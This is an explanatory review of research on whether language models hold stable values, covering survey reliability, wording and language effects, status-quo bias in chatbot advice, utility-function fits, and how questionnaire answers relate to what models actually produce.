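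The same people answered 34 candidate items on altruism, inequality and comparing oneself with others. Epper and Mitrouchev used a machine-learning method to rank the items by how much they helped to predict the choices, and kept six, which take under two minutes to answer. They then tested the six items on 100 respondents whose data they had not used to train the model. The model assigned 60 of them to the right type, whereas always guessing the most common type would have been right for 43. The six items did no worse than the full set of 34, which had given the right type for 57.

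This is good evidence that a short scale can provide information about people's conduct, but that information is limited for any one individual. Of the 40 people the six items classed as selfish, 31 were selfish, while only 14 of the 32 classed as altruistic were altruistic. The items explained 30% of the variation in how much people disliked having more than the other person and 19% in how much they disliked having less.

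Some of the six items are also odd measures of an attitude. The item that best predicts people's dislike of inequality asks what they would do in almost the same task as the experiment. Another, read literally, is about giving up a large part of one's income to make people who are worse off slightly poorer. Epper and Mitrouchev connect it with solidarity, and answers to it did help to predict choices, presumably because many respondents read it as a question about sacrifice. An item chosen because it predicts choices works only as long as new respondents read it the same way.

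The link between paid choices and political views was weaker still. Measures based on those choices explained 1.5% of the variation in support for redistributive policies, while the six-item scores explained 4.8%. Epper and Mitrouchev suggest that the scores may contain less error or reflect people's norms more directly. The scores may also have predicted support better partly because both they and the policy question rely on self-reports.

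### What a researcher must show again for a model

These results depend on facts about people that a researcher cannot assume for a model. When someone gives the same answer after six months of news, work and changing moods, the agreement suggests that something in her has lasted. A new session with the same model involves no such interval, and the closest equivalent is a change in the context.

The retest coefficients also depend on differences between respondents, so a coefficient of 0.32 or 0.65 has no direct equivalent for a single model. A coefficient computed across many models would show how well the items distinguish those models from one another. Hufe and Weishaar's pairs are a better starting point, because a researcher can ask one model to divide the earnings of fifty pairs in each of two sessions and check whether it makes the same distinctions both times.

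Adding items may not improve reliability as much as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts, because the formula's assumptions may not hold for a model. Items that are equivalent for people may not be equivalent for a model. If a model answers ten items in one conversation, its earlier answers become part of the context for later ones, so the errors may not be independent. Asking each item in a new session solves that problem, but if the items are all worded in the same direction, averaging them still does not remove the effect of a tendency to agree.

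The link between answers and choices also needs new evidence for models. Epper and Mitrouchev's scoring rule comes from Americans who had incomes and received real money, and an item about sacrificing one's income has no clear meaning for a model without one. The items on a fair society avoid this problem because they do not mention the respondent's own resources. But it is unclear which society a model's answers would refer to, and the Norwegian and Italian averages suggest that this could matter. Before using any of these scales to predict what a model would do, a researcher would have to have the model make distributive choices and compare those choices with its answers.

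## Asking the same question in other ways

The easiest way to check a model's answer is to ask the question again in a different form. Rewording the income question or reordering its options doesn't change what it asks about incomes, so a model with a stable value should give roughly the same answer each time. New facts or a different policy may rightly change the answer.

### Why form can change an answer

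A model's reply depends on its whole context, so any change to the prompt can change the reply. "Reducing inequality" and "levelling incomes" may describe the same policy, but writers who use one phrase tend to view the policy differently from writers who use the other, and a model trained on their texts may continue each phrase accordingly. If the options are labelled A to D, the model may be more likely to produce some letters than others, whatever they stand for. A model told to reply with a single digit cannot answer "it depends". If it reasons before it answers, its reasoning becomes part of the context, so an opening remark about incentives may lead to a 3 and one about poverty to a 6. Translating a question from English into French can also change the answer, because the French version resembles different training texts.

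Critics found that early models' answers changed with the way a question was asked. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) showed that answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options, and that models tended to choose whichever option was labelled A. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that models answered a political quiz differently when the instructions no longer forced them to pick an option. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (Moore, Deshpande and Yang, 2024) found more consistency than these critics had expected, though less on controversial topics than on others.

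These results are hard to reconcile because researchers had not agreed on how much variation is too much. Later researchers dealt with this by comparing the variation caused by changing the form of a question with a difference they cared about, such as the one between two models or two countries.

### Rewordings, tone and refusals

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models. Earlier researchers had used the same questions to place models on a cultural map, which arranges countries by how traditional or secular their people's values are and by how much they stress survival or self-expression. Nguyen and Ahmad asked each question under 30 different instructions, in a neutral, a friendly or a combative tone, and also repeated it ten times under a single instruction. For each model and question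 they computed a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. When the ratio is above 1, the noise in a model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models, so asking once cannot reliably distinguish the model from the group average. The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 model-question pairs (42%). The ratios were worst for the question on whether abortion is justifiable, with a median of 1.38 and a maximum of 5.56.

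The ratio depends on the other models as well as on the one under test. Suppose a model's answers to an income item have a standard deviation of 0.3 across repeats and 0.6 across rewordings. If the averages of the twelve models have a standard deviation of 1.2, the ratio is 0.75 and the item passes. If the other models are more alike and that last standard deviation is 0.6, the ratio is 1.5 and the item fails, although the model under test has not changed. The ratio shows whether an item distinguishes models, much as the retest coefficients for fairness items show whether those items distinguish people.

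An item can also pass even though one model's answers to it keep changing. The question on whether homosexuality is justifiable had a low median ratio of 0.57, partly because four of the models always gave the highest possible answer. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's answer differed from its reference answer under 25 of the 29 other instructions. Nguyen and Ahmad call these changes "sign flips", but they counted any different number as a flip, not just reversals. The model's answers had a standard deviation of only 1.23 on a ten-point scale, so most of the changes were probably a point or two.

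Some of the variation counted as noise may be reasonable. All 30 instructions told the model that it was a human being, but some specified an average or typical person and others a world citizen. Answering for an average person requires estimating what other people think. One of the ten questions is about national pride, and a world citizen might sincerely report less of it than an average person.

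Tone is a cleaner test, since a friendly instruction gives no reason to change one's values. Changing the tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by no more than 0.11. Even so, all ten models placed on the map fell in its self-expressive half under the neutral tone. These results support a rough description of the models, but give little support for naming the country that one of them most resembles.

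Nguyen and Ahmad could not place the other two models because they refused some questions. Llama3.1-8B declined the questions on homosexuality and abortion under every instruction, and AceGPT-7B, a model built for Arabic speakers, declined the one on national pride. A careless analyst could count a model that always refuses as perfectly stable, because its answers never vary. But leaving the refusals out can remove the most useful questions, since models tend to refuse the contested ones that would reveal most about their values.

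Researchers can reduce refusals by rewording a question or insisting on a number, but the result may be an answer to a different question. Nguyen and Ahmad first asked about "the role of God" to get round a refusal by AceGPT-7B, and this was the least reliable of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the survey's own wording, "How important is God", the ratio fell to 0.95. If a model refuses to rate abortion but gives a 7 when the instructions forbid refusal, the 7 shows what it answers under that instruction, and the refusal may be a better guide to how it treats the topic in ordinary use.

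Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell had already questioned this kind of research in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). According to Nguyen and Ahmad, Khan et al. tested five leading models and found that the models' answers were unstable, that a model's resemblance to a culture on some issues did not predict its resemblance on others, and that prompts could not reliably make a model represent a given culture. The second finding matters most for claims about values, because a value is supposed to carry over from one issue to the next.

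### Reasoning and sampling

In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) varied how models produced their answers. He put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models, in English, German and Czech, and compared the answers with those of people in six countries. The models either gave only a number or wrote a justification first. He also compared greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, with sampling, which draws at random.

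To measure distance, he rescaled every answer to run from 0 to 1, squared the difference between the model's and the public's average answers to each question, and took the mean of the squares. On this measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians 0.069. With written reasoning, Mistral was 0.022 from the American public when he used sampling, about as close as one Western country is to another, but 0.188 away when he used greedy decoding, nearly three times the distance between Germans and Iranians.

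The square roots of these figures correspond to typical gaps of about 1.3 and 3.9 points on a question with answers from 1 to 10. Rounding explains little of the difference. A greedy answer must be a whole number, while an average of many samples can be 6.4, but this alone adds at most half a point to the gap.

The effect of reasoning depended on the model and the decoding method. With sampling, reasoning brought Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen closer to the American public but increased EuroLLM's distance from 0.059 to 0.125. With greedy decoding, it roughly doubled the distance for Mistral and Qwen. Libovický recommends using reasoning and drawing at least 100 samples, partly because this is closer to how people use chatbots. He notes that most earlier studies drew between one and ten samples.

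Realism is a good reason to follow this advice if the claim is about the assistant that people use. Closeness to a national average is not a good reason, because a model could have stable values that differ from everyone's. His results also do not show which version of Mistral's answers expresses its values. All four setups used the same weights, so if a researcher reported only one, the answers would reflect the choice of software settings as well as the model's opinion.

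### Changing the language

Translating a question keeps its meaning roughly constant but may change which society it seems to be about. A French version of an item on income differences in "society" could be about France, and the right answer might be different there. This justifies different answers across languages less well when the items are general statements about markets or authority.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass to five models in English, Spanish and French. This questionnaire has 62 statements, 18 of which, including some on redistribution, give a score from left to right on economics. Another 43 give a score from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions. The researchers put each statement to the model in a separate session and repeated the whole questionnaire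 four times. Lower economic scores are further left, on a scale from −10 to 10:

| Model | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −5.65 | −3.53 | −0.87 |
| GPT-4o | −5.68 | −5.75 | −6.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | −5.71 | −5.81 | −7.43 |
| Qwen-2.5 | −6.28 | −6.28 | −5.96 |
| Mistral Large | −4.87 | −6.59 | −6.18 |

All fifteen economic scores are left of centre and fourteen of the fifteen social scores are libertarian, so the general direction of these models' answers is similar across languages. Comparisons between models are less consistent. In English, the three OpenAI models are within 0.07 points of each other on the economic scale, which suggests that their position hardly changed from one generation to the next. In French, they are spread over more than six points, with the newest model furthest left. Four or five of the ten pairs of models change order between English and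 Spanish or French, depending on the language and the scale, though some of these models were almost tied in English.

A bad translation could have caused the differences, so the researchers repeated the test with independent machine translations. The new Spanish version worded 55 of the 62 statements differently. Thirteen language effects had not depended on a few particular statements in the first test, and twelve of them kept their direction and again did not depend on a few statements. The official translations alone therefore don't explain the pattern, but individual effects depended on the wording. Qwen-2.5's answers were 0.31 points further left in Spanish than in French with the official versions, and 1.06 points further right with the new ones.

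Five of the 18 economic statements accounted for 57% of the total shift between English and Spanish. Someone who asked only three or four questions might include some of these five, or might miss them all and conclude that language made no difference.

Weeber and colleagues (2026), whose work Levy Yeyati and colleagues discuss as a counterexample, however, found very few significant differences between languages when they tested models on 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in five Western European languages. They tested only the six of fifteen screened models that passed their robustness checks. Models that answer consistently when a question is reworded may also do so when it is translated, so the two results need not conflict.

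*Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, a preliminary draft by Han and Liu, compares models' answers in English and Chinese. Han and Liu gave four models, two American and two Chinese, 260 items from the World Values Survey in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They asked each item 300 times in each version so that they could compare the full spread of answers, not only the averages.

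On most items, a model's answers in English and Chinese largely overlapped, but each model had a minority of items on which they differed considerably. Overall, answers grouped more by language than by developer. An American and a Chinese model's answers in English tended to be closer to each other than to either model's own answers in Chinese. Results in the two Chinese scripts were nearly the same. If values belonged to a model's weights and showed directly in its answers, we would expect the answers to group more by developer than by language.

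### New facts and existing policies

Han and Liu also tested a change that could rightly alter an answer. Before some of the questions they added a paragraph of information with a liberal or a conservative slant. They then placed the answers on a single scale with an item-response model, a statistical method that gives more weight to items that separate respondents well. In their version, the probability that a respondent picks option k or higher is:

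P(answer ≥ k) = logistic[a · (θ − bₖ)]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Here θ is the respondent's position from liberal to conservative, bₖ is the position at which a respondent has a 50% chance of picking option k or higher, and a is how sharply the item separates respondents. If new information makes a model's answers more conservative, its θ rises.

The conservative paragraphs had their largest effect in English. They had little effect in simplified Chinese, where they moved some models' answers slightly in the liberal direction. The liberal paragraphs had a strong effect in simplified Chinese and little in English. One liberal paragraph said that immigration adds $36 billion to $72 billion a year to the incomes of people already living in the country. This could be a good reason to think better of immigration, but it is equally good in both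 languages. Part of the asymmetry may come from the models' initial answers, because a model that already gives liberal answers has less room to become more liberal.

The paragraphs also support different kinds of claims. A conservative one on immigration reports a poll in which large majorities in seven European countries thought immigration had been too high. The poll is evidence about public opinion, but only indirect evidence about whether immigration is good. A respondent with settled values could be persuaded by the figure on incomes but not by the poll, so to separate learning from suggestibility, researchers would have to vary the relevance of the information as well as its slant.

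Changing whether a policy already exists is a harder case. Wynes, Shah and Milardović (2026), in *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, gave six chatbots policy dilemmas that set emissions cuts against animal welfare, biodiversity, consumer freedom or equality. According to ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026), the researchers combined the four topics with three user roles and two phrasings, varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, and presented every policy once as new and once as already in place. This gave 4,800 prompts per chatbot. Another AI model sorted the replies, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand.

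The chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. So in at least 36 of every 100 pairs, a chatbot recommended keeping a policy that it did not recommend introducing. Someone who saw only the dilemmas about existing policies would think the chatbots strongly favoured the policies, but the dilemmas about new policies would suggest the opposite. The average over both versions is 52%, which shows almost no preference either way.

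Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reported that the chatbots were 7.5 times more likely to recommend the existing course. That figure is an odds ratio, and the probability only about doubled, from 34% to 70%. These overall percentages give an odds ratio of (0.70/0.30) / (0.34/0.66), or about 4.5. The published figure is presumably higher because it comes from comparisons within each scenario.

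Some preference for existing policies is defensible, because repealing a rule has downsides, people may have made plans around it, and its existence suggests that someone once thought it worthwhile. But this defense does not fit every case. In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asked whether wind turbines should pause during bird migration, which would reduce their emissions savings by 1%. The chatbot advised against introducing the pause, which suggests that it gave the birds almost no weight. When the pause was already policy, it advised against repeal. Unless repeal has substantial downsides that the prompt did not mention, the two answers do not reflect a consistent ranking of birds and emissions. An equality policy should also be tested both ways, because a model that would keep it but not introduce it has given no clear evidence of how much it values equality.

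### Whether people do the same

People's answers also change with wording, and nobody concludes from this that people have no values. The comparison is fair for the preference for existing policies, which people also show. In *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023), a nationally representative sample rated a town layout that favoured walking and cycling lower when it was planned than when it was already in place. This difference affected ratings more than whether people cycled or drove. In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (2026), people made choices in conversation with a chatbot, and describing one division of a budget as the existing one raised the share who chose it from 14% to 51%. This 37-point shift is about as large as the chatbots' shift in the climate dilemmas, although the questions were different and another scenario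 in the same study showed no effect.

Other effects appear to be specific to models. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports a study in which models' moral advice changed systematically depending on whether "yes" or "no" expressed a given choice, while people's did not. Both models and people preferred doing nothing to acting, but the models' preference was stronger. A questionnaire that works for people may fail for models, because its designers had no reason to guard against wording effects that people don't show.

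Even where wording affects models and people by the same amount, a model's answer is no better as evidence. With a wording effect of 37 points, one answer to one version of a question is a poor guide to the priorities of a person or a model. But sensitivity to wording does not by itself prove that a model lacks values, because people with firm commitments can also answer two versions of a question differently, especially when they have not thought about it before.

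### Whether newer models are steadier

Newer models are steadier across languages in some respects. On the economic scale that Levy Yeyati and colleagues used, GPT-3.5's score shifted by 4.8 points between English and French, GPT-4o's by 0.9 and GPT-5.2's by 1.7. On the social scale, the shifts were 4.2, 2.4 and 0.8 points. GPT-5.2's economic score barely moved between English and Spanish.

Larger models do not necessarily give more stable answers when questions are reworded. GPT-4o exceeded Nguyen and Ahmad's threshold on six of the ten questions. The smaller GPT-4o-mini, tested in the same way, exceeded it on two, and the tiny Qwen2.5-3B on none. The more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded it on one, but its true noise is probably higher than measured because the researchers used settings that removed variation between repeats.

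ScholarPeer reports that two newer models from 2026 showed the same preference for existing policies as the original six, and that the choice of chatbot accounted for only 6.2% of the variation. Switching chatbots would therefore do little to remove the effect, so a researcher would have to ask each question in both directions.

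## Long questionnaires and consistent patterns

Rewording a question can change almost any single answer, but a pattern across hundreds of questions may survive rewording. Two large studies found such patterns and concluded that language models have values. They make the strongest survey-based case for that claim.

### 242 questions in 625 settings

In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 106 models on 242 World Values Survey items about religion, politics, economics and social life. Every model answered each item in 625 settings, for a total of about 150,000 answers per model. The settings described the respondent's circumstances using four factors, each with five levels (5⁴ = 625): economic pressure, social norms, risk in the community and place in a hierarchy.

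Zhang and colleagues converted every answer to a number from 0 to 1. Five language models then classified each item by which of Schwartz's ten basic values it expressed, and a majority vote settled disagreements. A model's score for a value comes from its answers to the items assigned to that value, with some items counted in reverse. Each model was scored in 625 settings, which gave it 625 sets of ten scores. The researchers compared these with the scores of about 95,000 people who had taken the same survey.

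The models' clouds were compact and lay at or beyond the edge of the human range. Most models were further from the nearest country than any two countries are from each other. Nine of the twelve commercial models in the main comparison were closest to a type of person the researchers call the "Dynamic Challenger", who makes up about a tenth of the human sample. Zhang and colleagues call this pattern value crystallization and conclude that the models have an intrinsic value system.

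They then split a model's scores into parts:

scores = prior + environment + cognition + remainder

The prior is the model's score without added instructions or written reasoning. Environment is the shift that a setting causes, and cognition is the shift that written reasoning causes. Settings about social norms changed eight of the ten scores significantly, and settings about hierarchy changed six. Written reasoning made the models about 12% less sensitive to the settings overall, but more sensitive to those about risk.

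Scores for power, stimulation and hedonism changed most, while scores for benevolence and universalism, the value that includes equality, hardly changed. This result best supports the view that models value equality, because the researchers designed the settings to put pressure on the answers.

### Whether the study could have found no values

Zhang and colleagues observe that models' answers to subjective questions vary between runs, which they call "swing", but that models also tend to return to certain stances and resist correction, which they call "rigidity". They demonstrate both mainly with a task that has little to do with values. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 predicted which emoji belonged with a tweet, five times for each tweet. On more than half of the tweets, the five answers were not all the same. Yet the models repeated their most frequent answer more often than they were right, by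 39 percentage points for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek-V3.

Any respondent with a favourite guess on a hard task would show such a gap, though the researchers treat it as evidence of rigidity. They also did not try to correct the models during the test.

They go on to define a model's values as the stable orientation that explains both the swing and its limits. This definition is very easy to meet. The model imagined earlier, which gives a 6 to every statement about society, would have perfectly stable scores and would therefore count as having values. The equation can't be used to show that a model lacks values, because the prior is whatever the model answers by default and the remainder absorbs anything the other terms miss. The researchers' predictions of how scores shift could have failed, and they explained a respectable 60% of the variation on average, but a model can react predictably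 to its circumstances without having stable values.

The comparison with people is a better test, but like the effect sizes in the overwork experiment, it compares differences among many people with variation within one respondent. If one woman answered 242 questions in 625 imagined settings, her results might also cluster more tightly than those of her country. Zhang and colleagues also interpret similar results differently. They take the commercial models' low spread as a sign of a well-formed core. A group of smaller open models had an even lower average spread (0.110 against 0.159), but they describe those models' values as only partly formed because the models' centres were scattered across the map.

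Some of the study's own results count against stability. Zhang and colleagues tried to shift all ten scores in two small models, and counted a shift as effective only if it was about the size of typical differences between nations. On a second dataset, changing the prompt was enough for 17 of the 20 scores. The exceptions were tradition in both models and security in one. They had predicted the least demanding method that would work for each score, and were right in 14 cases, fewer than the 17 they would have got right by always predicting that a prompt would be enough.

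The labels on the scores are also doubtful. All five models that sorted the items, four of which were also tested, assigned "how important friends are in your life" to stimulation and conformity, although Schwartz's scheme puts concern for people close to you under benevolence. Nearly a quarter of the human respondents scored low on all ten values, which is hard to reconcile with Schwartz's view that people rank values against one another. The Dynamic Challenger scores high on power, yet power is not among the top three values of any of the twelve commercial models. The study therefore gives good evidence that models have typical answers to this survey, but much weaker evidence about which values those answers express.

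### Choices between pairs of outcomes

An agreement scale lets a model endorse everything, so a better test makes it choose between options. For *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They presented each pair in both orders and repeated the questions to estimate how often the model chose each outcome.

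They then tried to summarize all of a model's choices with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that preferred outcomes have higher numbers. Because models do not always choose the same way, each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the probability of choosing x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose a model compares three outcomes: incomes become more equal, the economy grows faster, and a new museum opens. For simplicity, let the square root equal 1 for every pair. If the model chooses equality over growth 69% of the time, equality's average utility is 0.5 higher than growth's, because Φ(0.5) is 0.69. If it also chooses growth over the museum 69% of the time, growth's average utility is 0.5 higher than the museum's. Equality's is then 1.0 higher than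 the museum's, so the model should choose equality over the museum 84% of the time, because Φ(1.0) is 0.84.

If the model usually chooses equality over the museum, a single scale describes all three choices. If it usually chooses the museum, its preferences form a cycle, and no set of utilities can reproduce them. A model that picked a random favourite in each pair would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples. In the largest models Mazeika and colleagues tested, less than 1% of triples were cycles. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately in larger models.

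Two results suggest that the utilities reflect more than a habit of answering "A" or "B". The researchers could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. They also asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

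A habit of agreeing cannot explain these results, because every answer favours one outcome over another. A habit of answering "A" favours neither outcome once the researchers average over both orders of the options, so they treat it as indifference. That may be right, but the order of the options may also have affected the answer more than their content did.

Coherence is also a weak requirement for having values. A program that always chose whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and a utility function would fit its choices perfectly. A utility function makes it easy to check whether more equal outcomes rank higher across many topics, even when they require giving up something else, but a good fit does not guarantee that they do.

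Critics focused on the paper's claim that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They pointed out that the model was choosing which piece of news implied a better world, not whom to save. When one critic reworded the options to make clear that saving one group meant letting the other die, GPT-4o and its smaller version showed much weaker preferences between nationalities.

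The researchers replied that they had meant to ask about states of the world. They had also found that the utilities held up under other phrasings and at different points in long coding sessions, which is better evidence of stability than repeating a question in a fresh session. But they accepted that models do not have a single utility function, because the values models placed on lives in different countries were much closer together when the models reasoned in writing. A ranking may stay the same under these changes even when the size of a trade-off does not, so the evidence supports claims about what a model ranks higher more than claims about how much it would give up.

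### What 45 questionnaires have in common

If questionnaires measure the same properties in models as in people, a questionnaire about empathy and one about dislike of uncertainty should rank models differently. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires designed for people, on topics such as personality, values, emotion and wellbeing. They presented each item separately and calculated one score per questionnaire for each model.

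They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance, and the second for 12.0%. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the first component more strongly than 0.5, either positively or negatively. The correlations for empathy, mindfulness and the need for firm answers all exceeded 0.9, although the questionnaires for these traits are supposed to measure different things.

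The researchers had three people rate 300 items to find out what the component reflected. Models at one end of the component tended to agree more with statements about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less with socially desirable statements. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, their answers differed less from one another on many of the items behind the component. This suggests that many of the original differences came from how readily each model describes itself as having experiences.

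The human constructs therefore do not fully apply to language models. A model could score low on a compassion questionnaire because it declines to claim any feelings, rather than because it gives little weight to suffering. An item such as "I care about equality" can cause the same problem, while "Incomes should be made more equal" largely avoids it because it does not refer to the respondent.

Plisiecki and colleagues' explanation is only partial. The six properties that raters judged, including inner life and desirability, together explained 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items were related to the component. The 47.1% figure is also based on one summary score per questionnaire, which keeps only the strongest pattern in that questionnaire, so the first component may account for less of the variation in the full set of answers. The study compares models with each other, so it cannot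 rule out that some individual models have stable values. It does show that when two models score differently, they may not differ in the trait the questionnaire names.

### A moderate average from opposed views

A long questionnaire can still mislead if a researcher reports only the average. *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared 31 models with American legislators, Supreme Court justices and voters. The models voted on 495 bills, decided 59 court cases and answered 46 questions from a survey of 60,000 voters. They did each task in the role of a legislator, judge or voter, so the results describe how they answer in those roles.

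Compared with the legislators, the models looked moderate on the main dimension that separates the parties. On a second dimension, usually associated with civil rights, the median model was more liberal than 86% of Democrats in Congress. Most models resembled voters who call themselves strong Democrats. A model's overall position therefore depended on the comparison group and the questions.

Views on particular topics differed even more. Mistral Nemo gave strongly liberal answers on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative ones on gun control and the police. It would have looked liberal on four questions about healthcare, conservative on four about the police, and moderate on an average over all topics. GPT-4o came closest to being consistently partisan, with views similar to those of strong Democrats on nearly every topic.

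To measure consistency, Aldahoul and colleagues coded each liberal answer as −1 and each conservative answer as +1, then calculated the variance of each respondent's answers. The median voter had a variance of about 0.8, meaning about 72% of their answers were on one side. Strong partisans averaged 0.6, or about 82%. Most models were close to the strong partisans, but on another measure, most of the models examined were less consistent than the median voter.

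Inconsistency here means departing from American party lines, and a model can do that and still have coherent values. A libertarian might support both abortion rights and gun rights because she values freedom from government. A model's mixed answers could likewise follow from some other priority, and its choices between policies could still fit a utility function perfectly. But the result makes it risky to generalize from one topic. If the model's answers to four items on income and wealth show concern for equality, its answers on policing or immigration may not.

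### The Economist's test and rival explanations

According to Il Post's *I chatbot sono moderatamente progressisti*, The Economist gave the World Values Survey, a long questionnaire, to 25 models in June 2026 and placed them on the cultural map described earlier. All but one fell in the half that stresses self-expression, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Flash were further toward self-expression than Sweden. The exception, Talkie, was trained on texts published before 1931 and gave more traditional answers.

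Talkie is evidence that shared training text is one cause of the pattern. The Economist, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), explains that models absorb the social mores of the texts they learn from. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar utilities, and suggested overlapping training data as the reason. Il Post describes a study of 38 languages in which answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom tended to be closer to the government's position than answers in English were. Talkie is limited evidence, though, because it is only one model and may differ from the others in more than the age of its texts. Even if training text fully explained the pattern, models could still have values, since people's values are real even though they also acquire them from the society around them.

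Developers' later training is another cause. Zhang and colleagues compared models before and after the training that teaches them to follow instructions, and found that it shifted the scores in every model family they examined. It moved Qwen models towards the human average but early Llama models in a different direction. The company that built a model is also a poor guide to its position on The Economist's map. The investor Tunguz (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 nearly coincide there, while DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are far apart.

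This training could give a model a general priority, or it could teach the model approved answers to familiar questions. Either would produce consistent scores on a well-known survey, especially one whose questions the developers' raters might recognize. The results would differ on unfamiliar questions. A model that generally prioritizes equality should do so on a new problem, such as how to share water between settlements on another planet, but a model that had learned only approved answers might not have one that fits.

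Socially desirable responding, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good, is harder to separate from values because many values are desirable. Plisiecki and colleagues cite Salecha et al. (2024), who found this tendency in language models. In Plisiecki and colleagues' own data, desirability was more strongly related to the main component than any other property they had people rate. A model might therefore agree that society should look after the poor because agreeing sounds kind. A researcher could test this by asking the model to choose between two statements that people find equally respectable, such as one favouring equality and one favouring personal freedom. Desirability would then give the model little reason to prefer one over the other, so consistently choosing equality would be better evidence that the model prioritises it.

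### From four items to 242

A long questionnaire can show whether a model's answers on income resemble its answers on schooling or policing, and whether it contradicts itself. It also averages out quirks of wording that affect only a few items. It therefore helps establish recurrence and generality, the first two of the four steps from an answer of 6 to the claim about values. Four items could do little more than suggest a pattern on one topic.

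More items do not remove an error that all the items share. Suppose that 40% of the variance in models' answers to one item comes from a real priority, 20% from a shared tendency such as choosing the desirable answer, and 40% from independent noise. Averaging reduces only the noise:

| | 4 items | 242 items |
|---|---|---|
| Real priority | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Shared tendency | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.002 |
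| Reliability | 0.86 | 0.997 |
| Share due to the real priority | 57% | 66% |

Reliability becomes almost perfect, but a third of the variance is still unrelated to the priority. Asking each item in 625 settings does not remove a tendency that is the same in all of them. Researchers have to use a different kind of evidence, such as forced choices, options matched for desirability, or observations of ordinary replies.

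In the summer of 2026, The Washington Post asked several chatbots open questions about American politics. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93%. The Economist had placed Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same family, beyond Sweden on its map. The two Gemini models may differ, but the questions also differed, and only the Post's open questions let a model present both sides.

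## Whether answers predict what a model does

By Schwartz's definition, values guide choices, so the main test of whether a model has a value is how it behaves. Suppose one model agrees that incomes should be more equal and another disagrees, but both divide money, advise users and summarize debates in the same way. Saying that the first model values equality would then only restate its survey answers. People affected by a model, such as someone whose benefits claim it handles, also have more reason to care about its behavior than about questionnaire answers they will never see.

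Everything a language model does consists of producing text, so the line between answers and conduct is less clear than it is for people. Researchers have four kinds of evidence. Hypothetical choices are the closest to a survey. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), for example, told models that they had between $5 and $15 and asked how much they would give to another player. A model has no use for the money it keeps, so it loses nothing by giving. Replies to ordinary users, such as advice or a reference letter, are closer to conduct because writing them is an assistant's normal work. Actions taken with tools have direct effects, as when an agent approves a payment. Records of deployed use show what a model wrote for people who were not studying its values.

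### Questionnaires and replies to everyday questions

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers about themselves with the replies they are likely to give users. It covers eight open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and GPT-OSS families. Each model answered two established questionnaires on Schwartz's ten values, one with 40 items and one with 21.

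The study used 104 real questions that people had put to chatbots, advice columns and online forums, each with five possible replies, for a total of 520 question-reply pairs. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how closely the replies matched their own thinking and filled in a values questionnaire. A reply counted as expressing benevolence if people's benevolence scores had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their ratings of that reply.

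The researchers then computed each model's generation probability for every reply and gave each value a score:

score(value) = average over questions of [average of log P(reply | question)]

The inner average covers the replies to one question that express the value. A higher score means the model is more likely to produce such replies.

Each method ranks the ten values for each model, and a rank correlation measures how similar two rankings are. It is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The two questionnaires correlated at 0.74, averaged over the eight models. The replies correlated with the longer questionnaire at only 0.31 and with the shorter one at 0.28. Personality tests gave a similar result. Two questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.77 and with the replies at 0.26 and 0.11.

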